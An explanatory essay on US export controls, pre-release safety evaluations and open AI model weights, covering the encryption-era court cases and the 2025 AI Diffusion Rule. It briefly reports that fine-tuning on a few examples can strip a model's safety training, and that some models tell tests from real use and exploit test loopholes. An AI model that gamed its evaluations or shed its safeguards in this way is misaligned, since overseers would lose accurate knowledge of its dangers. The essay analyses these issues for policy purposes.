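# Export controls and security testing alongside the open release of AI model weights

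## Open weights, export controls and evaluations: the basics

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released models this way. Other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run on servers controlled by the developer or its partners, and customers use them over a network. Governments worry that the most capable systems could help people break into computers or make weapons, and have responded with export controls and evaluations. Export controls require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities, ideally before outsiders can use it. Both are difficult to combine with open release. Export controls work by refusing particular recipients, but anyone can use a public download page. Evaluations are most useful before release,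 because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

### What weights are and what their holder can do

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They determine how the model behaves by setting how it prioritises different aspects of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The finished files cost almost nothing to copy, even though the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

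Most open-weight releases are not open source in the strict sense, because the developer keeps the training data and training code private. People who download the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. This matters little for security, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

A user with hosted access can do much less with a model than someone who holds its weights. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the provider can log the exchange, block the request, close the account or withdraw the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model offline, study its internal workings, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) and pass on the altered version, all without the developer seeing it.

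Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, because developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and more training can reverse that. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, and the attack also worked on Meta's open Llama-2. Closed models therefore share this weakness, but a provider can screen fine-tuning jobs or shut the service down, which nobody can do for a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

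The number of people who could exploit this depends on the size of the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Gomes points out that compressed versions of small models run on consumer hardware. Exploiting a model also takes less skill than it seems, since one competent group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

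Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one it has already opened. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can share it again. Open models are also harder to correct. A provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it.

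### What open release is good for, and what it risks

The same properties bring large benefits. Some research on how models work internally and how to make them safe needs direct access to the parameters. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and look for flaws, and security testers can attack the model with the tools a real adversary would have. Defenders can run the model on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities, without depending on a handful of providers. A hospital or law firm can keep its records on its premises, and a user without a reliable internet connection can still use the model. Small companies can build on a model they could not afford to train, which puts some competitive pressure on the largest firms. Speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs.

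Independence from foreign suppliers is perhaps the benefit of open weights that matters most to governments outside the United States and China. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that only 30 of these offer the specialised chips AI needs. Most other countries have to choose between downloading weights developed elsewhere and sending their data to somebody else's servers.

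Gomes goes further and argues that restriction can reduce safety, because users who lose a legitimate channel move to offshore or informal providers, where nobody can audit them. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, and includes an American prosecution over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips and a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show people evading chip controls and office rules, but they don't measure what happens when a government restricts weights. The economic case also relies on indirect evidence. Özcan and colleagues concede that studies of open-weight models' own economic effects are scarce, and infer the likely gains from older research on open-source software and open science.

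Losing oversight of how a model is used is as serious a risk of open release as removable safeguards. A developer who has published weights cannot see who is abusing them, trace an incident back to a user or ensure that machine-written text and fake video are labelled. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that closed models share. Harm can also be accidental. Fine-tuning on innocent data sometimes erodes a model's refusals without the user noticing, and a flaw in a popular base model turns up in every product built on it. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred. They did not take this as evidence of safety, because a dangerous threshold might become visible only after a model that had crossed it was released.

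### Five routes by which a capability spreads

Publication is only one way for an ability to reach new hands.

1. *Published weights.* Meta released its Llama models with licence terms that prohibited military use. According to allegations that Özcan and colleagues cite, Chinese military users took them up anyway.
2. *Theft.* An intruder or a disloyal employee copies the weights of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.
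3. *Distillation.* Somebody puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by systematic querying.
4. *Hosted access.* A user in Jakarta types a request, a model in an American data centre does the work, and the answer travels back. The weights never move, but the user has the benefit of them.
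5. *Independent training.* Another developer builds a comparable model for itself. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model of January 2025, despite American restrictions on chip exports to China, and on several benchmarks it matched OpenAI's o1.

A model obtained by one route can also spread by another. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a model trained independently in one country became available for free in every other. A thief could post stolen weights online. A distilled model can also be posted for download, beyond the control of the provider whose model's answers were used to train it.

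This limits what any one developer can achieve by keeping its models closed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If a gap of that size persists, keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities, perhaps by months, and how much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

### How an American export control works

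The United States controls exports of civilian and dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

The first question is whether the EAR apply to an item. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of American origin and located anywhere in the world. Some foreign-made items also qualify, because they contain controlled American parts or software or because their makers used certain American technology. According to BIS's *Part 734*, being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence, which is the government's permission for a transaction. A BIS brochure for newcomers explains that whether a company needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

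An export is any shipment or transmission out of the country, including carrying a drive onto a plane or sending a file abroad. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, letting an engineer from India on a work visa read controlled source code in Seattle counts as an export to India. BIS does not apply this rule to lawful permanent residents or to "protected individuals" under immigration law.

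These definitions fit items that are transferred from one party to another, and they are harder to apply to hosted AI. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats access to the weights as probably a release of technology. But a customer who only sends prompts never sees the weights, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

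BIS normally imposes licence requirements by public rule. It can also require a single company to get a licence for named exports by sending it what exporters call an is-informed letter. Section 744.22 gives BIS one such power, which applies where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Officials then review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these letters as private, fairly common in the control of chip exports to China, and often a forerunner of public restrictions. They are also quick to issue, and Under Secretary Kessler, who heads BIS, has said that they do not necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do, S&P Global reported. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one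 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and access to them, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented.

The published exclusion is the decisive provision for open weights. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. There are two exceptions. Certain encryption software remains controlled unless it meets extra conditions, a rule left over from the 1990s disputes that also produced court rulings on published code. Files that let a machine tool or 3D printer make a firearm also remain controlled.

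A company that sends its weights privately to one foreign customer is exporting them and may need a licence, but if it posts the same weights publicly, the exclusion very probably puts them beyond the EAR. A download agreement that forbade users to pass the weights on might make the exclusion unavailable, since it would restrict further dissemination. The exclusion makes sense for a textbook or a conference paper, where control after publication would be futile, but with a dangerous model, a government might want to prevent publication itself.

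### What a pre-release evaluation measures

Evaluators look at a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. Capability is what the model can do for a determined user, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or helping a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen. The strength of safeguards is how much effort a user needs to get past the model's refusals and any filters around it. A highly capable closed model may still be acceptable because its provider keeps the filters running and watches for abuse.

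Testing a model's safeguards is much less useful when its weights are open, since users can remove them. The release decision then has to depend mostly on what the model can do after a hostile user has modified it. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way, by fine-tuning them as an attacker might. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open release should raise concern at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

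After testing a model, a developer can release it, delay it for more testing, add mitigations, or withhold it. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Mitigations for an open model have to be built into the weights and withstand attempts to remove them. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues found this ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. A developer can also stage the release, giving the model to auditors and then to progressively larger groups before the public gets it.

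Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, so an evaluation may fail to detect a dangerous ability. Even a bad result does not by itself stop a release, because most risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote, and an evaluator without legal powers can only report what it found.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

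How dangerous a model is usually depends on what else a criminal could use. Many analysts therefore assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose.

Suppose that with today's tools the chance of a certain kind of serious cyberattack is 1.0% a year, and that a new open-weight model would raise it to 1.1%. The model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, so a developer whose rule allows any release that adds less than 0.2 points can go ahead. Now suppose nine more models come out, each adding 0.1 points to the level at the time of its release. All ten releases comply with the rule, but together they double the yearly chance of an attack to 1.0 + (10 × 0.1) = 2.0%.

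The main objection to marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues also raise, is that small increases like these can compound into a large one. The concept is still useful. Refusing the tenth model alone would have lowered the figure only from 2.0% to 1.9%, and the public would have lost that model's benefits. The arithmetic supports a second limit, on the total risk added since a fixed date. This limit creates a dispute about fairness, because the last developer is restricted for risk that earlier developers added.

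It is also hard to decide what belongs in the baseline for measuring the risk an open model adds. If the baseline includes closed models, an open model of equal ability seems to add almost no risk, even though a provider can later restrict a hosted model but can't withdraw published weights. If the baseline includes whatever foreign competitors have already published, each developer can point to the previous release to argue that its own is harmless. Both approaches also assume that someone can estimate the added risk, which depends on who attacks, what other tools they have, and how well defenders have prepared.

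The effect of each of these instruments depends on which of the five routes it touches, and when. Chip controls can slow independent training, but they do not restrict access to weights already online. An evaluation can affect publication only if it is finished beforehand and someone acts on the result, while an order to a provider can cut off hosted access even after launch.

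## Encryption software: how published code left export control

The United States has tried once before to keep freely copied software out of foreign hands. Until late 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption, including software, as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and officials feared that strong encryption would hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

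In June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Berkeley doctoral student Daniel Bernstein sent the State Department an encryption program called Snuffle to ask whether he needed a licence to publish it. The weapons rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein found the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to show how. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything on its own because it left out the hash function.

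The department replied that Snuffle was a munition. It told Bernstein that he would need a licence for the source code, for a paper setting out the mathematics and for a set of instructions in plain English, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence.

### What the rules covered and how code got out

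In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, under the EAR. This encryption was no longer classed as a munition, but Commerce still treated it more strictly than other software. It withheld the exception for publicly available software, along with those for research results, software already available abroad and products with little American content. It also widened the definition of "export" to include posting encryption software on any internet site that foreigners could reach, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep them out. As a result, making encryption software public did not exempt it from the rules, and a professor could not argue that he exported nothing by putting a file on his own American server.

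Printed code remained exempt even when the same code in electronic form was controlled. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked Commerce whether the encryption controls covered five programs and a chapter of his textbook on computers and the law. Commerce found that they covered four of the programs. It allowed free export of the printed chapter, but the same chapter in electronic form would need a licence if it contained controlled code. Commerce recognised that a foreign reader could type or scan printed code back into a computer, and it reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

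Some people posted their programs online despite the controls. The government opened a criminal investigation into Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, for doing so, and it found James Demberger in violation of the weapons rules. Others held back, including Junger, who told the court in Bernstein's case that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the law. These accounts come from opponents of the controls and don't measure how widely the software spread. But they show that prosecuting the person who posts a file doesn't remove the copies, a weakness that would also affect controls on open weights.

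### Two rulings on source code

Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that people must get official permission before they publish. American courts presume that prior restraints on speech violate the First Amendment. The government answered that source code was different from a recipe or a blueprint because it could direct a computer without communicating information to anyone.

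In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. A computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. Cryptographers, the majority found, use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and a colleague can compile the code and test whether the idea works. The majority also rejected the claim that any practical function strips a text of protection. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, it pointed out, and that should not give the government power to license speech. (People now direct language models in ordinary English, so the example has aged well.)

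The panel then found the licensing scheme's procedures inadequate. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges considered hardly a limit. An application had to be resolved or sent to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline. Internal appeals had no deadline beyond "a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, requires a licensing scheme for speech to have a short fixed deadline, prompt judicial review and a censor who bears the burden of proof. The encryption rules lacked the first two, and the panel saw no need to decide whether the third applied.

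The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no view on object code. It also left open the possibility of a prior restraint where publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, which the government had not argued. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and access to the courts might have survived.

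Judge Nelson dissented. He thought most people who download encryption code want to use it rather than read it. He concluded that exporting it was more like conduct than speech, and that Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to his own academic work. Judge Bright, who gave the majority its second vote, wrote separately that he saw merit in this view.

A year later, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. They compared code to a musical score, which everyone accepts as expression although most people cannot read it. But they gave more weight to what the code does, which in their view does not remove its protection, though it does affect how far the government may regulate it. National security could outweigh the interest in free exchange if the government showed that the harm was real and that the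 rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges could not tell from the record whether the encryption controls met this standard, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

If that standard applied to weights, the government would have to show that restricting an American model reduces the danger, which is hard when a comparable foreign model is already free to download. This is close to the question of marginal risk, except that the burden of answering it would fall on the government.

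### How the controls ended

Neither ruling ended the encryption controls. After Bernstein won in May 1999, the Department of Commerce said its rules "currently remain in full effect" while the government considered an appeal. That September the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so no court has to follow it, though lawyers can still quote its reasoning.

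The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 Commerce exempted publicly available encryption source code from the licence requirement, and in April the Ninth Circuit returned the case to the trial court. Bernstein continued his suit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. He lost in 2003 without a ruling on whether they were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* attributes the defeat to lack of standing, meaning that he had not shown an injury he could sue over. His own website, cr.yp.to, attributes it to lack of ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not ready for a court, and adds that the government had backed away from its regulations at a hearing in October 2002.

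A blog post from the time, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), describes this as a strategy in which the government eased its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, and promised not to prosecute people whom the letter of the law still covered. The sequence of events fits that reading, but it also fits officials deciding that the controls no longer worked or cost American companies too much. Either way, Commerce changed the rules itself, under pressure from the courts.

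### The published exclusion and its two exceptions

Published encryption code left the EAR in stages. For a time it was still subject to the regulations but could be exported without an individual licence, under a standing exception in an older text of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current rule is in § 734.7, the exclusion for published material.

The eCFR gives five examples of how to make technology or software public so that the exclusion applies:

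1. subscriptions open to anyone who wants the information, including paid ones;
2. libraries and other collections open to the public;
3. unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the public can generally attend;
4. public dissemination in any other form, including on the internet;
5. submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public if it is accepted.

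Paragraph 5 covers material that is not yet public. A developer might try to rely on it when sharing weights with outside researchers before an open release, but the developer would have to argue that weights are a representation of knowledge and that sharing them early resembles submitting work to a journal. Sending the weights to a business partner to give it a head start would be much harder to defend.

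Nothing in the general rule depends on how dangerous the material is. BIS deals with danger through exceptions, and has written two.

The encryption exception covers software classified as 5D002. It does not apply to object code that is publicly available if the corresponding source code meets the criteria in § 742.15(b). A program published without its source code therefore does not qualify for the exclusion from export control. If the same condition applied to AI, most open-weight releases would not qualify either, because they come without their training data and code.

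The firearms exception is more recent. BIS added it in January 2020, when the government was moving many guns and the files for making them from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce. According to the Federal Register (2021), an injunction kept files for 3D-printed guns on the munitions list until 26 May 2021. The exception keeps software or technology under control if it meets three tests:

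- it is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, in one of the listed classes;
- somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format;
- it is ready to load into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that can make the part.

Neither a published book on gunsmithing nor a drawing that a machine cannot use meets these tests, so the exception depends on what a machine can do with a file. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) listed one class of firearm, 0A501, and the current text lists four, although the added classes may only be a reclassification of guns that the rule already covered.

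Both exceptions show that a regulator can narrow the exclusion without abolishing it. BIS could add a paragraph for the weights of models above some threshold of computing power or tested capability, but it had not done so as of August 2026. It exempted open weights when it first controlled closed ones in 2025, and Chinese drafters have since proposed their own public-domain exclusion. Weights would be harder to describe in a rule than gun files, because the same file can translate a letter or help break into a network.

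### How far the comparison with weights holds

Encryption code and model weights can both be copied with almost no effort, so an order issued after publication is too late to stop them from spreading. This is the strongest part of the comparison. A control on open weights would therefore have to apply before release, as the encryption licences were meant to.

Model weights are much larger than the encryption code that was published. Snuffle would have fitted into a letter. Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Printed at 500 numbers to a page, they would fill 5.6 billion pages. That is far too many to export as a book, and a person would learn nothing by reading them.

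Cost is a more important difference between encryption software and AI models. A graduate student wrote Snuffle, and a competent cryptographer elsewhere could have written something similar from the published mathematics, so controlling the code did little to control the ability. Few organisations can pay for a leading AI model, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Readers of a paper explaining how a developer trained its model cannot reproduce the model without the money and the chips. Withholding the weights therefore keeps back something that publishing the ideas would not provide, and the government has only a few developers to watch instead of every mathematics department.

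This makes a control on weights more practical than the encryption rules were, but only for developers subject to American law. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A BIS licence requirement would not bind a Chinese laboratory that trains and publishes its own model. Commerce also faced foreign competition over encryption, and it refused to exempt software that was already available abroad. It could do the same for weights, but this would hold back American developers while foreign users download other models.

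Another difference is that encryption software ran on an ordinary computer, whereas the largest open models need specialised chips. A government that controls chip exports therefore still has some influence over these models after publication. That influence weakens as developers produce smaller models with similar abilities.

The encryption episode is good evidence that published files cannot be recalled, but weaker evidence that controlling them before publication is hopeless. The encryption rules failed in large part because other people could easily write the same software, whereas the most capable AI models are not yet easy to reproduce.

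### Are weights speech?

If weights are speech, a rule that requires a licence to publish them is a prior restraint and has to satisfy something like the standards in *Bernstein*, whereas the government has much more freedom if weights are merely a product.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are closer to a product. People use source code to express ideas, while weights function primarily as instructions for a machine. On this view, the reasoning in *Bernstein* counts against open weights, because the court relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that courts have repeatedly upheld safety restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than "opaque model weights".

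The case for protecting weights has to rest on expression outside the weights themselves, and one possibility is the model's output. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what a language model produces is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what a model may tell people. If he is right, a ban on distributing the model might burden speech as a ban on printing presses would. Salib, writing in the Washington University Law Review, argues that the output is not protected speech, because it has no protected speaker. He still accepts that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen. His position would give weights some protection, though less than a newspaper has.

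Supporters of open release can also cite *Bernstein*, where the majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the author's claims. Researchers use published weights in the same way, to check a developer's claims about a model and to study how it works inside. This argument is reasonable for a university group that releases a model alongside a paper but less convincing for a company that releases one to win customers, and a court might well treat the two differently.

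A court that found weights both expressive and functional would probably turn to the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, applies this test to AI systems that act as well as talk. To pass, a regulation must fall within the government's constitutional power, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Preventing cyberattacks is plainly an important interest, but the last requirement is harder to meet. A rule covering every model above a certain size would restrict many harmless ones, whereas a rule based on tests for dangerous abilities would fit the interest more closely if the tests worked well.

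No American court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech, and the encryption cases leave most of the related questions open. *Bernstein* and *Junger* both concerned source code. *Bernstein* did not address object code, which resembles weights more closely because it is meant for machines. *Junger* did not settle whether national security justified the encryption controls. In a third case, *Karn v. Department of State*, a trial court upheld the weapons rules without deciding whether source code was speech. No court has considered whether BIS may remove weights from the published exclusion, because BIS has not tried to do so.

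Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and proposes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The safeguards in *Freedman* are the obvious model: published criteria, a short deadline, prompt review by a judge, and a requirement that the government justify its refusals. A licensing system with these safeguards would have a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech. Even if they are not, the safeguards would prevent officials from delaying an application indefinitely or refusing one without explanation. BIS's is-informed letters offer few of these protections.

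The difficulty with this proposal is the deadline. *Freedman* concerned film licensing, and a cinema that wins its case can show the film a few months late. Evaluators may need those months to find out what a model can do, and if a judge allows a release that turns out to be dangerous, no later ruling can bring the weights back. A government would therefore want more time than *Freedman* seems to allow, and it would have to persuade a court that the delay is justified because publication is irreversible.

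## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: controlling closed weights, exempting open ones

The United States first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but did not control published weights. BIS never enforced the rule and later rescinded it. The text is still worth reading closely because it explains which weights BIS considered too sensitive to send abroad and why open ones were not among them.

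### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS lists each kind of item it controls under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The new one, 4E091, covered the parameters of any AI model whose training took 10²⁶ or more operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to do that many. The count included the original training run and later fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

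BIS chose to control weights because competitors can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public, or reverse-engineer them. It reasoned that a hostile government could not use such a model if it could get neither the weights nor the thousands of chips needed to train its own.

BIS used the number of operations used in training as a proxy for a model's capability, citing evidence that more computing generally produces a better model, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because controls on smaller models would not have worked. Companies already stored the weights of those models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. China's draft export controls use the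 same figure.

### Where controlled weights could go

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Whether it got one depended largely on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. BIS listed 19 favoured places, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Taiwan. For a recipient based anywhere else, officials would begin with a presumption of denial. One passage of BIS's explanation applies that presumption to every application, but the regulation limits it to recipients from outside the list.

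Most companies from the listed places would not have needed to apply, because they could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had two conditions:

- the recipient had to be located outside Macau and a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- it had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with these, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

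A Japanese company could therefore have kept an American model's weights in Osaka, or in its own data centre in Brazil, if the storage was secure enough. A Brazilian company with equally secure storage there would probably have been refused a licence. BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule for permanent employees of companies from the listed places, so an American developer could have let an Indian engineer on its staff work with the weights without a licence.

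The rule covered weights that had never been in the United States. Under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR because of the equipment used to make it. BIS applied this to AI by treating a data centre as a factory and its chips as the machinery. If a data centre abroad used chips subject to the EAR to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights came under American jurisdiction wherever they went next. An Indian developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed American permission to give the weights to a customer in Kenya, or even to another company in India. Finishing the training on other hardware would not have removed this requirement.

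BIS also warned American cloud companies that if they trained a controlled model for a company based outside the listed places, or for that company's American subsidiary, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A provider that ignored signs of such a plan could be liable for helping to break the law.

These controls did not restrict hosted access. The Brazilian company could have kept using the same model over a network, and BIS presented such access as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from advanced AI while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

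### A threshold that moved with open models

Two exclusions took models out of 4E091. One was for weights that someone had published, as § 734.7 defines the word. It had no upper limit, so a developer could post a model of any size. BIS also let people build on published models in private. They could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher, and keep the result closed without needing a licence to export it. (The National Law Review gives the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

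The other exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best open one. These models were exempt even if their training had passed 10²⁶ operations, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told its clients. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. This argument concerns marginal risk, with published models as the baseline.

The exclusion gives the threshold a simple form. Let *N* be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best one anybody has published. A closed model trained with *C* operations was controlled only if

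*C* ≥ max(10²⁶, *N*).

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed figure was probably the threshold in effect. Once *N* passed 10²⁶, the threshold would depend on open models instead.

This example uses three invented models. Alder, whose developer intends to publish its weights, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Birch and Cedar are closed and took 8 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, respectively. The example assumes that matching an open model takes as many operations as its developer used to train it, and that nothing else on the market matters.

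| Model | Operations | Before Alder's release | After Alder's release | After someone publishes a 9 × 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (open) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Excluded: published | Excluded: published |
| Birch (closed) | 8 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled | Excluded: below *N* |
| Cedar (closed) | 2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Excluded: below *N* | Excluded: below *N* |

Before its release, Alder is controlled like the others because its weights are not yet public. Releasing it ends the controls on both Alder and Cedar, because *N* rises to 3 × 10²⁶. Birch is more advanced than any open model, so it stays controlled until somebody publishes a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The developers of Birch and Cedar have done nothing in the meantime. The allowance for private fine-tuning also grows, from a quarter of 3 × 10²⁶ to a quarter of 9 × 10²⁶, which is more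 than twice the original threshold.

The open developer's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese laboratory that published a strong enough model would have released American closed models from American export control. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the US government's model evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July CAISI judged another, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If those estimates are right, 4E091 would have covered a leading closed model for roughly six to eight months before an open one caught up. As long as closed developers stayed ahead, some of their models would have remained controlled, but only the most recent ones.

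The test was harder to apply than the example suggests. BIS describes the exclusion in terms of how powerful a model is, while the note to 4E091 counts operations. The two measures can disagree because, as BIS pointed out, closed developers have private methods that get more ability out of the same computing. If a developer used such methods to train a closed model stronger than Alder with only 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, whether it was controlled would depend on whose methods were assumed in estimating the operations "needed" to match Alder. An exporter could classify its own model with the help of government guidance, or ask BIS to do it.

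A more worrying problem is that the comparison used "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model could score below the best open model overall and still be better than any other model at designing pathogens. The rule would have exempted its weights even though BIS's argument that nobody would steal them would be wrong.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

BIS gave policy reasons for the exemption and did not claim that it lacked the authority to control published weights. As far as it knew, no open model had yet crossed the threshold. The best open models were also less capable than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better methods.

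BIS then weighed the benefits of open release against the risks and decided that the benefits were greater "for now". Most of the benefits it considered were general ones, such as safety research by small groups, products from small companies and outside scrutiny of a model's dangers. It noted, for example, that many of the leading translation applications came from small firms using open models. The weights of a closed model are available only to the developer, partners who have negotiated for them, and anyone who steals them.

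The exemption followed the advice of another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had reported on open weights in July 2024. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence on the risks and benefits of open models, including how far they lagged behind closed ones, and to compare that evidence with set thresholds for changing its approach. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks but attached no such threshold to the exemption, so even if a new danger emerged, the exemption would have stayed in place until officials amended the rule.

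### Did the exemption defeat the purpose?

BIS's reasons for controlling weights are also the best argument against its exemption for open ones. It warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that after a single diversion it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading. If the developer publishes the weights, that organisation can download them on the day of release. The rule would have made theft and private transfer harder, but it would not have restricted publication, which gives the most people access to the weights.

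In January 2025 this gap was mostly theoretical, because the models that worried BIS were all closed. It would have become real as soon as a developer published a model above the threshold. A company could have posted such a model's weights on a public website without a license, even though an application to export closed weights to one well-guarded building in São Paulo would have faced a presumption of denial.

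This also gave developers a reason to publish their weights, since publication removed every licence requirement. That reason was probably weak for an American company with a leading closed model. It makes its money by keeping the weights to itself, and it could still sell hosted access worldwide and store the weights with allied companies. Developers of weaker closed models had even less reason to publish, because the other exclusion already exempted them.

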